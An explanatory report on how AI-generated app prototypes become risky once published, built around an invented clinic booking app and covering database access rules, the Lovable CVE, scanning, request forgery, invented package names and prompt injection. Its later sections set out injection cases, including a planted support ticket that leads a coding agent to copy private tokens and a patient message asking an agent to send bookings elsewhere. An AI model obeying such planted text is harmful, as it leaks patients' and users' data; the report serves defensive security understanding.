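# Whether AI-Generated Software Prototypes Become Risky When Connected to the Live Internet

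## What changes when a prototype goes online

A software prototype is an early working version of a program, made to try out an idea before anyone depends on it. Making one used to require a programmer. Since 2025, a person who has never written code can describe an app to an AI system, ask for changes and have a working version within hours. Some of these prototypes then go online, where strangers can reach them and they may hold other people's data. Researchers have begun to measure how much risk going online adds, and whether it matters that an AI system wrote the code.

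Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named the practice "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change without reading it, pasting error messages back in without comment, and trying to "forget that the code even exists", which he thought tolerable for throwaway weekend projects. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Willison (2025) applies the term only when nobody has reviewed the code. If a person has read it, tested it and can explain it to someone else, he considers the work ordinary software development, even if an AI wrote the code.

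Common usage is looser. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner writing, found that 69% of its contributing sources describe vibe coding as turning natural language into code, and that developers disagree about whether the term covers code that a person still inspects and edits. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing risk because it refers only to code that nobody has read. But the distinction is getting harder to make. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) reports that he no longer reviews every line his AI tools write, even for production software, and that this makes him uneasy. The broader term "AI-generated app" covers any application whose code an AI system mostly wrote, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

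### Platforms for beginners and agents for programmers

A prompt-to-app platform such as Lovable or Replit runs in a web browser and turns a user's description into a running app. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) compared the screens of four popular tools. Replit, Lovable and Bolt put a chat window beside the running app, while Cursor, sold as an AI code editor, keeps the code in view. Lovable also hosts the app and supplies its database, user accounts and file storage, so the user never has to set up a server. *Shift-Up* (2026) used Lovable to build and host an interface within a couple of prompts, but went no further than a prototype because the platform limited the available choices and would have made the app awkward to move elsewhere.

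A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that uses tools to write, run and change code over many steps. Programmers often run one from the command line on their own machines, where it may be able to use stored files and passwords. In *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide by doctors for other doctors, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues recommend the platforms to beginners. They advise readers who use agents to consider a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can use.

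Neither kind of tool is limited to one kind of user, but the platforms made it easier to turn an idea into an app with a public address. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows an app for managing school trips that was built without expert help. The tool made significant mistakes, but the paper concludes that non-programmers can get the apps they need this way. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Claude Code or Lovable. For half of them, the first and last recorded changes were less than nine days apart, and about 11% of the web apps were live on the internet.

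A finished look can also mislead the builder. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, describe how their own prototypes seemed ready to demonstrate within minutes, with polished screens and features they had not asked for. But the requirements the tools wrote for those prototypes often left out security. The omission isn't visible on the screen, because an app with no access checks looks the same to its builder as an app with good checks.

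### A clinic's appointment app

For example, a practice manager at a small clinic who does not program could describe an appointment app to a prompt-to-app platform over a weekend and have it working by Sunday evening. Patients would be able to pick a free slot, leave their name, phone number and reason for the visit, and get a text reminder. Staff would see the day's appointments.

The clinic is invented, but real cases resemble it. Ong and colleagues describe a calculator for the interval between eye injections, built in less than fifteen minutes, and an eye-drop calendar for cataract patients that began as a Lovable prototype. According to *Une vidéo YouTube a convaincu un médecin d'utiliser l'IA*, a health practitioner in Switzerland used a coding agent to build a patient-management system and put it on the internet.

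When a patient opens the clinic app's web address, the patient's browser downloads a page and runs the code inside it. This is the browser page, or front end. The patient picks Tuesday at ten and presses a button, and the browser sends a request to the server, a program on the platform's computers. For the server, this request is an incoming connection. The server checks that the slot is free and adds a row to the database, which holds every booking. The day before the appointment, the server makes an outgoing connection to a text-message company, which sends the reminder. This company is one of the outside services the app relies on.

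The text-message company has to know whom to bill, so the server includes a key with each request. This key is a secret, which means any password, key or token that grants access and must not reach the user's browser. If the AI system puts the key in the browser page, the reminders still go out and the manager notices nothing. But every visitor's browser downloads a copy, and anyone who finds the key in the page's code can send messages at the clinic's expense.

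Two further checks control who can see which data. When the receptionist logs in, the app checks who she is, which is authentication. When she asks for Tuesday's list, the app should also check that her account is allowed to read it, which is authorization. Even if authentication works, a mistake in authorization might let a patient with a valid login read every other patient's reason for visiting.

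For simple tasks, some apps let the browser page query the database directly, without going through the server. The database itself must then check authorization through row-level security, a set of rules that specify which rows each user may read or change. The manager has probably never heard of these rules, and the app may work without them.

### The same app in four states

With little change to its code, the app can exist in several states, which differ in who can access it and what it can access.

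| State of the app | Who can reach it | What it can reach | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one laptop, with invented data | The manager | Whatever the laptop can reach, unless a sandbox limits it | Her time, her own files, and money if the app uses a paid service |
| In a private preview | The manager and people she lets in | The test database and any service she has linked | Test data, plus any real data she has entered |
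| Public, with real data | Anyone with the address | The live database and the text-message service | Patients' details, the clinic's bookings, and money through a leaked key |
| Public, and able to act on outside services by itself | Anyone with the address, and anyone whose messages it reads | Email, calendar and other accounts, with permission to change them | All of that, plus records in those accounts and messages sent in the clinic's name |

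Running a prototype on a laptop is safer than putting it online, but the prototype can still reach outside services. Willison mentions people who ran up thousands of dollars in charges by vibe coding against a paid service with no billing limit, which can happen even if nobody else uses the prototype. He praises Claude Artifacts, an Anthropic feature for small apps, because it runs generated code in a sandbox that blocks requests to other sites. Beginners can do little damage there, but they also can't build apps that fetch outside data or send text reminders like the clinic's.

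Previews are designed to be less accessible than published apps. Lovable's development preview is open only to logged-in users with access to the project, and Replit's preview addresses are temporary and private by default. These defaults are sensible, but they don't control what data the preview contains. If the manager loads last month's real appointments to test the calendar, the preview holds patient data before she has published anything.

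Publishing on Lovable takes two clicks. After the manager's first click, a dialog suggests an address and Lovable runs a quick security scan; her second click publishes the app. According to Lovable, anyone with the address can visit an app with the public setting, while some business plans let the owner restrict access to logged-in members of the organization. That restriction would suit a staff rota but not an app for patients, who need access from outside. Replit warns customers that outsiders can reach published projects from the open internet and that AI-generated code still needs a security review, especially where it handles logins, database queries, secrets and data.

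The last state requires another decision by the manager. Suppose she adds an AI agent that reads patients' messages, moves their appointments and writes to the local hospital about referrals. The public app already made outgoing connections, but its code fixed when each reminder went out and what it contained. Now a model chooses the action based on text that strangers wrote. Any of them can attempt prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats outside text as instructions. What such a message can do depends on the permissions the manager has given the agent.

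### Flaws, exposures and harm

Suppose the server hands over any booking whose number appears in a request, without checking who sent it. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to read, change or disrupt what they should not. It was already there on Saturday, but it endangered nobody while the app was on the manager's laptop. Once she publishes the app with real bookings in it, there is also an exposure, because outsiders can reach patients' data, whether or not any of them has tried. A stranger who downloads the bookings has exploited that exposure. Harm is what happens to people afterwards, for instance when an employer learns why a patient saw a doctor, or a fraudster phones a patient and convincingly poses as the clinic.

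None of these guarantees the next, and an exposure does not require faulty code. The manager could misread the dialog and publish the staff page with the public setting, even though all the code works as written. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), a platform spokesperson argues that a publicly accessible app is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page is. This is right about breaches, but it leaves open whether the owner knew the app was public and whether the data in it belonged there. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when the app itself loses Tuesday's bookings.

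Risk is roughly the chance that someone reaches the flaw, times the chance that they use it, times the damage if they do. On the laptop, the chance that someone reaches the flaw is close to zero, and so is the potential damage, since the patients are made up. Publishing the app with real data raises both, even though the flaw hasn't changed. The manager can also lower the risk without fixing the flaw, by taking the app offline or deleting old bookings.

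This is why most practical advice on vibe coding depends on the audience and the data. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, would limit it to disposable software used by its author or a close group who understand and accept the risks. Willison accepts it for tools whose bugs hurt only their maker, but calls vibe coding software for other people "grossly irresponsible". Ong and colleagues sort tools into tiers. A personal tool with no patient data needs only its maker's own testing, a department's scheduling tool needs a second reviewer and a maintainer, and anything patient-facing or holding identifiable data needs formal validation and institutional review before real use. The clinic's app enters the strictest tier as soon as patients use it, even if the code is the same as when the manager was trying it out on Sunday.

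Security researchers describe flaws using two standard references, the OWASP Top 10 and the public CVE catalogue. The OWASP Top 10 lists the main classes of web application weakness. The booking flaw falls under "broken access control", which covers missing or incomplete authorization checks. A CVE is a catalogue entry for a specific known vulnerability in specific software. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In that case, weak row-level security let outsiders read user data from the databases behind Lovable-generated sites without logging in.

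A flaw in one clinic's own app would usually get no entry in the CVE catalogue, because the catalogue mainly serves people who run the same software. Counting CVEs therefore misses much of what can go wrong in one-off apps. The catalogue still matters to the clinic because its app is built partly from other people's packages. As Replit points out, new CVEs in those packages can appear after the app is published, so the app can become easier to attack even if nobody has changed it.

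### Connection and authorship

Two questions need evidence: whether connecting a prototype to the internet raises the risk, and whether having an AI system write the code adds to it. The chain from flaw to harm gives good reason to expect that connecting a prototype raises the risk, but evidence is still needed on how large the increase is and which connections cause it. The second question is harder because software written by people has vulnerabilities too, so counting those in AI-generated apps is not enough. Answering it requires comparing these apps with human-written ones of similar purpose and size, under similar conditions.

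Even a good comparison could not fully isolate the effect of AI authorship, since vibe coding changes more than who writes the code. Deng and colleagues note that flaws in generated code do not prove that the finished software is less secure, because developers may catch them in review, but the clinic's manager does not review her app's code. If her app turns out worse than a professional's, the cause may be the model's code, the missing review, or her not knowing what to ask for. The number of apps also matters. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues, so the total risk could grow even if each app were no worse than an amateur's handmade one. Without the platform, the manager would have bought a booking product or kept the paper diary rather than write an app by hand, so a fair account of what AI authorship adds has to consider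 those alternatives too.

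## How strangers reach the data of a connected app

Suppose the clinic's app lets the patient's browser query the database directly. Lovable builds apps this way by default and stores their data with Supabase, a database hosting company, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Security anti-patterns caused by AI coding tools*. v0, a similar tool from Vercel, routes requests through server code by default, so the direct design is common but not universal.

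### A key that everyone has

Supabase stores the data in Postgres, a widely used open-source database, and automatically generates a web interface for it. Any program that can send a web request can request rows through this interface. Each request carries a key, so the app's page includes one, which is the same for every visitor. Supabase's *API keys*, a guide for developers, calls this the publishable key (the "anon" key in older projects) and explains that it identifies the app, not the person using it.

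Finding this key in a page's code is therefore not a leak. In *Hacking Moltbook*, about a Supabase-based social network for AI agents, the security company Wiz likewise says the key is safe to expose if the owner has configured row-level security properly.

Once a patient logs in, her browser also sends a token that proves who she is. Supabase assigns each request to one of two database roles, `anon` for people who have not logged in and `authenticated` for people who have. Before returning any data, Postgres checks the role's grants, which determine whether it may read or change a table at all, and the table's row-level security policies, which determine which rows it can access. For years, Supabase's default settings granted both roles full access to every new table. In a project with those settings, only the policies prevent a stranger from reading or changing the data.

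### Four appointments under three sets of rules

The clinic's table might look like this, with letters in place of the long account numbers that a real table would hold.

| id | patient_id | slot | reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Tuesday 10:00 | Rash |
| 2 | B | Tuesday 10:30 | Pregnancy test |
| 3 | A | Thursday 9:00 | Blood test results |
| 4 | C | Thursday 9:30 | Depression |

An anonymous visitor should see none of these rows. Patient A should see rows 1 and 3, and patient B should see row 2. The rules determine what each of them can actually get from the database, assuming the old default grants.

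| Rules on the table | Anonymous visitor | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with row-level security off | All four rows | All four rows | All four rows |
| Any signed-in user may read | Nothing | All four rows | All four rows |
| Each row belongs to its owner | Nothing | Rows 1 and 3 | Row 2 |

The middle rule is weaker than it sounds. Patients create their own accounts in this app, so a stranger can become a signed-in user in a minute. The rule has proper uses, such as a staff directory that every member may read, but the clinic needs the last one. Adapted from Supabase's *Row Level Security*, it looks like this:

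```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;
revoke all on table appointments from anon, authenticated;
grant select on table appointments to authenticated;

create policy "Patients read their own appointments"
on appointments for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = patient_id );
```

The first line turns on row-level security. Without it the table is open, but once it is on, the publishable key gives access to no rows until someone writes a policy. The second line removes the default grants, which would stay in place if someone only added a policy. The third gives signed-in users permission only to read (`select`).

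The rest of the code defines the policy, which applies only to reads by signed-in users. Postgres checks the condition after `using` for each row and returns the row only if its `patient_id` matches `auth.uid()`, the account number from the login token. For a visitor without a login, the account number is empty and matches nothing. Wrapping `auth.uid()` in a `select` speeds up the query without affecting security, because Postgres can then look up the number once per request instead of once per row.

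Booking an appointment needs its own grant and policy, with a `with check` condition that tests the new row. Without that condition, patient A could create an appointment in patient B's name. The receptionist needs another policy that lets her read everyone's bookings. Supabase stores two kinds of extra information about each account, and users can edit one of them. If the policy uses the editable kind to identify staff, any patient can mark themselves as staff and read everyone's bookings.

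These rules apply to whole rows. If the manager adds a column for the doctor's private remarks, patient A can read the remarks about her own visits, even if the page never displays them. Everyone should be able to see the calendar of free slots, but it must not reveal who took the other slots. A separate table solves both problems. Postgres can also restrict access to single columns, but a beginner is less likely to know that. By default, a view in Supabase (a saved query that looks like a table) ignores the policies on the table beneath it, so a view of this week's bookings could expose the patients' details that those policies protect.

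### Why the app looks finished either way

When patient A opens "My appointments", the page requests her bookings from the database and shows the same two under all three sets of rules. Under the first two sets, however, only the page's request limits her to her own rows. The page runs on her device, so she can send the database a different request. The manager never does this when clicking through the app as a patient would.

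A rule that is too strict, by contrast, is easy to spot. The calendar comes up empty, because Postgres leaves out the rows the rule blocks instead of returning an error. The manager would notice within a minute and ask the AI system to fix it. But a rule that admits every signed-in user fills the calendar just as well as the correct rule does, so she can't tell from the screen which fix she got.

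Hiding a button has the same weakness. The app might show "Cancel any booking" only to staff, but the button sends a request, and a patient can send that request without it. Professionals make this mistake too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY* describes a flaw that its Claude Mythos Preview model found in Supabase's own dashboard. The dashboard turned off its AI features for projects that customers had marked as holding sensitive health data, but only the page in the browser applied the restriction. The server still accepted requests for those features if a member of the organization sent them directly.

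Supabase also issues a secret key, called the "service_role" key in older projects, meant for server programs that the builder controls. Requests with this key skip every policy. If the AI system puts it in the page, perhaps because it makes a permission problem go away, any visitor can copy it and read or change all the data. Supabase now rejects browser requests that use its newer secret keys, so this mistake breaks the app, but a copied key still works from other software. The older keys lack this check. Escape's *Methodology*, from a security company that scanned thousands of vibe-coded apps, reports that such keys were often easy to retrieve from the page code. Once someone has copied the key, deleting it from the page doesn't help, and the owner has to replace it and cancel the old one.

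### The record on Lovable's sites

CVE-2025-48757, the catalogue entry on weak row-level security in Lovable-generated sites, began with Linkable, a site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer found that he could read Linkable's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) says that he and his colleague Kody Low first thought the key in the page was the fault. The actual fault was that the table had no row-level security. According to Palmer, Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and the site, which later came back with a two-dollar fee.

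The next day Palmer and Low checked the projects in Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of 1,645. They got the list from the showcase itself, which had the same flaw. They emailed Lovable, which confirmed receipt on March 24 but never replied further, according to Palmer. On April 14 an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the flaw and posted about it, and Palmer and Low gave formal notice that they would publish in 45 days.

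Lovable added a security scan on April 24. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any policy, not whether the policy was right. A policy admitting every signed-in user would have passed. When he returned to Linkable in May, its policies restricted signed-in users but not people who hadn't logged in, and he added a record for himself marked as paid. He published his findings on May 29.

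Palmer and Low worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so they had a commercial interest in the story. But the Palantir engineer's discovery makes the story hard to dismiss for that reason, and Lovable didn't dispute in its formal objection that strangers could read the data.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) because an attacker can exploit it over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without tricking anyone. The entry rates the potential loss of confidentiality as high, the potential for tampering as low and the potential for disruption as nil. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same score and labels it critical. The US National Vulnerability Database gives no score of its own. The score describes how bad the flaw is for a site that has it, not how many sites have it,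 and a site that stores nothing private has little to lose.

The entry's first version, from May 30, included no objection from Lovable. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), last changed that August, marks the entry as disputed "because each individual customer of the Lovable platform accepts a responsibility" for protecting the app's data. The dispute is thus about whose fault the flaw is. Lovable has a point, since only the customer knows who should see what. The clinic's manager knows that patients must not read each other's bookings. But Lovable's AI system created the table and chose its rules, and the manager can't take responsibility for a setting she doesn't know exists.

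Palmer's technical disclosure, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), lists no fixed version for customers to install. The access rules are in each customer's database, so a better generator improves only new apps unless someone also changes the rules in the old ones.

Supabase takes much the same position on responsibility as Lovable, but it has also changed its defaults. In its review of 2025, Supabase (2026) reports that tables made in its dashboard now start with row-level security on, and that it emails owners whose tables lack it. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) describes a stricter default, under which a new table can't be reached through the web interface until someone explicitly grants access. This change began rolling out to new projects on May 30, 2026, and Supabase set October 30 as the date for existing projects. Supabase says the old default dated from a time when a person reviewed each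 new table, whereas AI tools now create tables that nobody reviews.

This is an improvement because forgetting a step now leaves a table closed instead of open. However, existing tables keep their old grants, and to get the app working, an AI system can add the new grant along with a rule that is too loose. Supabase's automated advisor looks for rules that could be stricter, but it can't distinguish private data, such as a clinic's bookings, from public data, such as a club's fixtures.

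### Why nobody has to be told the address

Strangers may find the manager's app even if she has given the address only to her patients. One way is through the certificate that lets browsers connect to the site securely. Public logs list newly issued certificates, along with the site names on them, so that people can spot fraudulent ones. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, who built decoy sites to study the visitors this attracts, point out that the logs also reveal sites that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

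For years, automated scanners have used certificate transparency logs to find new sites. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) recorded scans of a decoy minutes after it obtained a certificate. In August 2023, a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, saw the same thing on his own new site. The first scanner requested configuration files almost at once, and dozens of other requests followed.

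In *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025) report the shortest delay, with the first scanner arriving seven seconds after they obtained a certificate. They set up decoys in unused parts of an internet provider's network and added signs of use one at a time to see which visitors each one drew. They had also given some decoys common names, such as "www" and "mail" in front of the main address, and no scanner found any of those names until a certificate listed them. The experiment covered IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, which has far too many addresses for a scanner to try them all. In IPv4, the older system, a scanner can try every address in minutes without needing a list.

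But that kind of sweep only finds machines, and a hosting platform may keep thousands of apps on one machine. To get the right page, the scanner still needs the app's name, which it can find in a log entry. An app under the platform's own domain may not appear in the logs, because a single certificate can cover the whole domain without naming each app, but scanners can find apps through other lists. Escape gathered its apps from launch directories, Reddit posts and Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet. In Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, researchers took the addresses of 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The clinic's app could end up on such a list just because a patient posted the booking link on a neighborhood page.

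For eight weeks from May to July 2026, *InferD* (2026) ran a decoy that posed as a server running AI models. The first probes came within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. Of the sources, 71% sent one request and never came back, and many belonged to known scanning services. *InferD* warns against generalizing from one server, but the decoy's visitors resemble those in the other studies, most of whom seem to check what is there and move on.

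Scanners also don't look for everything. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a decoy that offered three specialized protocols for exchanging medical records and images. Over nine months it logged visits from 1,283 addresses, but the paper found no sign that anyone was scanning the whole internet for those protocols. The decoy didn't pretend to belong to a hospital and gave only fixed replies, so it provided little evidence about attackers targeting a particular clinic. A rare system may well attract less attention than a common one, but the clinic's app, despite its medical data, is an ordinary web page with one of the most common databases behind it.

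None of these studies measured how soon someone reads the data of a badly protected app. A first probe shows only that a machine has found the app's address. Getting from there to the data takes little more work because apps from one platform resemble each other. Escape worked out three ways to recognize a Lovable app from its public traces, and the app's page has to give the browser the location of its database. Someone who has found a missing rule in one app can use a program to check all the others for the same omission. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed exploitation of the Lovable flaw as automatable in June 2025.

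Unusual table names would not have stopped such a program. Until Supabase introduced its new publishable keys, anyone with an app's public key could get a list of its tables and columns. The new keys don't give access to that list, but the page still has to include table names in its requests for data.

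## Risks when generated software can call out to the internet

The clinic's app sends requests as well as receiving them. The text reminders are fairly safe, because the code determines where each one goes and what it contains. Outgoing connections become dangerous when someone outside the clinic can influence them, by choosing the destination, planting code for the app to download, or persuading an AI agent to send something it shouldn't.

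### Fetching an address that a user supplies

Suppose the manager asks for a way to attach referral letters. The AI system adds a box where patients paste a link, and the server downloads whatever is at that address and saves it with the booking. This works for patients who link to a letter, but a stranger could paste an address that works only from inside the hosting company's network, such as an administrator's page that has no login because outsiders supposedly can't reach it. The server, unlike the stranger's browser, may be able to open that page, and the app would then attach it to the stranger's booking as if it were a letter.

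This attack is called server-side request forgery. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) defines it as getting a server to send requests to places the attacker normally can't reach, including private networks and the server's own machine. The damage depends on what the server can reach. On a carefully configured hosting platform, that may include nothing useful to an attacker. But on many cloud machines, programs can get temporary credentials from an internal "metadata" address, and an attacker who obtains them may be able to get into the rest of the cloud account.

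Coding agents can have the same flaw. *AgentLens* (2026) describes it in Aider, a popular agent for programmers. In the test, a project's introductory file presented a metadata address as documentation, and Aider's task was to fetch it. Once the user confirmed, Aider made the request without checking whether the address was internal. The flaw is now catalogued as CVE-2026-10177. Confirmation helps only a user who recognizes the address, and the clinic's manager would not recognize it.

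To block the attack, the server must refuse every destination it doesn't need to contact. For referral letters, it might accept only links to two local hospitals. It must also check every redirect, because an approved site can redirect it to a forbidden one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) compares a program that rechecks every redirect with one that checks only the first address. Both pass the same functional tests, which never try a forbidden address. A simpler option is for the clinic to have patients upload the letter itself, so that the server fetches nothing.

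AI systems seldom add this check unasked. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found the flaw in scripts that AI wrote for people who do not code, to collect data from websites. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six leading coding agents on software with known vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code and asked each agent to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. Seven of the cases involved request forgery, and each agent attempted each of these at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of the project. Only 3 of these 126 attempts (2.4%) produced code that both worked and withstood the attack.

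One case came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models that lets users give the server a link to a catalogue of models. If the link began with `file://`, the server read a file from its own disk and returned the contents. None of the six agents wrote the real fix, which was a single check that the file was inside the models folder.

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with an extra sentence asking for secure code. This greatly improved the overall results for three of them, but the results for request forgery stayed among the lowest. Wu and colleagues argue that an agent can't work out the missing rule from the code, because the rule depends on which places the server ought to contact. Only the clinic's manager knows that the letters come from two hospitals. Naming those hospitals in the request might therefore work better than asking for secure code in general, but Wu and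 colleagues did not test this. The sample had only seven cases, and the original projects contained the same flaws, so the result doesn't show that AI systems do worse than programmers.

### Installing code from strangers

Most apps are built partly from packages, which are ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the manager wants bookings to appear in the staff's phone calendars, the AI system will probably add a calendar package, and the platform will download it while building the app. The platform makes that outgoing connection before she publishes anything, so this risk also applies to a prototype on a laptop.

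Language models sometimes suggest plausible names for packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails and the AI system tries something else. But Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code thousands of times, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next time a model suggests one of them, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. In the clinic's case, that code might find the text-message key or the database's secret key. This attack is known as "slopsquatting".

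*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of software packages invented by AI models. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples from two sets of tasks, one taken from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and one written by another model from descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models, and the samples contained 205,474 different invented names. The researchers also warn that looking up a name in the registry is a poor defense, since an attacker may already have registered it.

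An attacker also needs to know which invented package names will come up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten reruns.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was 4.8%, within the range of the other four. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered just one of them could reach several companies' customers. Churilov had earlier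 reported higher rates but withdrew them, partly because he had counted some correct code as errors.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small by current standards, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved reference material before they answered cut the rate to 11.5%.

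None of these figures measures how often anyone is attacked. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 (roughly 1%) had been registered about six months later. One of those packages carried malware and two were empty. He did not inspect the other 22, some of which may belong to defenders who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. The manager is therefore much more likely to see an error message than to install a malicious package. But registering a name is free, so the risk could rise quickly if more attackers tried it. On the other hand, Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages while they work, and these may invent fewer names.

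Attackers can also compromise real packages. On March 31, 2026, they published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for making web requests. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, notes that AI systems often specify a package's latest version instead of a fixed one. Rebuilding an unchanged app can then bring in code that nobody has tried before. Xie doesn't measure how common this is.

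The remedy for both problems is to let the build install only exact package versions that someone has already checked, and to stop the build if the AI system requests anything else. The manager can't judge a package's code herself, so the platform or a programmer would have to maintain the list of approved versions.

### Instructions hidden in outside text

Now suppose the manager has added the agent that reads patients' messages and moves their appointments. Its model receives her instructions, the patient's message and the clinic's records as one text. It has been trained to follow instructions, but it can't reliably distinguish hers from anyone else's. A patient's message might ask for a later slot and then add that the clinic's IT provider needs this week's bookings sent to a certain address for a backup. If the model treats this as a genuine instruction, it will use its tools to send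 the bookings. This attack is called prompt injection, and it can succeed even if the app's code has no ordinary bug.

Prompt injection can lead to server-side request forgery even in an app that has no field for entering links. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a tool that is meant to receive a harmless value from the model, such as an event number. A malicious message causes the model to supply a web address instead, and the server fetches it.

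In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that an AI agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data. Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of such attacks, but Willison considers 95% a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through. He concludes that users who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by not giving an agent all three.

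| What the clinic removes | How it might do so | Can a hostile message steal patients' details? | What the message can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Yes | Anything the agent has permission to do |
| Private data | The agent sees only the free slots | No, because the agent has none to give | Fill the calendar with false bookings, or send messages in the clinic's name |
| Outside text | The agent reads only what staff have typed | No, because the agent never reads it | Nothing |
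| The way out | The agent can't send messages, open links or write anything that patients can read | No, because the details have no route to the attacker | Cancel bookings, or mislead the staff |

The table supports Willison's argument as far as theft goes, since removing any one element prevents it. But each element is harder to remove than it looks. An agent that reads only the clinic's own database still reads outside text, because the database contains reasons for visiting that patients typed themselves. A route for sending data out can be just as hard to spot.

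### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis found all three elements in a single product, a connector that lets a coding agent work with a Supabase database. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker has filed one of them, with instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent follows them, the attacker can read the tokens by opening the ticket.

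Row-level security would normally keep the attacker out of that table, but the connector used the "service_role" key, which skips those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls this a stored prompt injection, because the hostile text sits in the database until an agent reads it. General Analysis demonstrated the attack on a database set up for the purpose, and no customer's data was breached.

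A stranger could use the clinic's bookings in the same way as the tickets, by booking a slot and typing instructions into the box for the reason for the visit. When the manager asks a coding agent to summarize the week, the agent might follow them and copy other patients' reasons into the stranger's booking, where the stranger can read them.

Willison points out that the connector's read-only mode, which Supabase already recommended, stops the stolen data from leaving because the agent can no longer write it to the ticket. This route is unusual because the data never leaves through a connection to an attacker's server, so a firewall that blocked every unfamiliar address would not have stopped the attack. Read-only mode would not help if the agent could also open web pages, because it could put the stolen data in a web address and visit it.

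Willison has collected many other routes that product designers missed. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work that could contact only a short list of sites. Anthropic's own site was on the list, so the hostile text included an attacker's Anthropic key and instructions to upload the files to the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and those emails could include images from outside sites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. To prevent theft, an agent that reads both strangers' text and private data must have no route by which the data could reach a stranger, including shared records and trusted services.

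### Harm that sends nothing out

Willison's test concerns data theft, so an agent can pass it and still do damage. A hostile message could tell the clinic's agent to cancel all of Thursday's appointments. The agent could do this if it can read the message and has permission to change bookings, even if it can't see anyone's reason for visiting and no data leaves the clinic. An agent that writes to the hospital about referrals could likewise put a false detail in a letter, which might hurt a patient more than a leak would.

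OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, has this limit too. It restricts outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI warns that hostile text can still reach ChatGPT and affect its behavior or the accuracy of its answers.

Preventing destructive changes therefore requires limiting what the agent can change. The booking system could let the agent alter only the appointment of the patient who wrote the message, and require the receptionist's approval for anything else. The system itself has to enforce this limit, because if the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, an attacker can send a message designed to make the model ignore it.

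### How well models resist in 2026

Newer models are harder to fool. Willison reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. The testers made 720 attempts using 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user each time.

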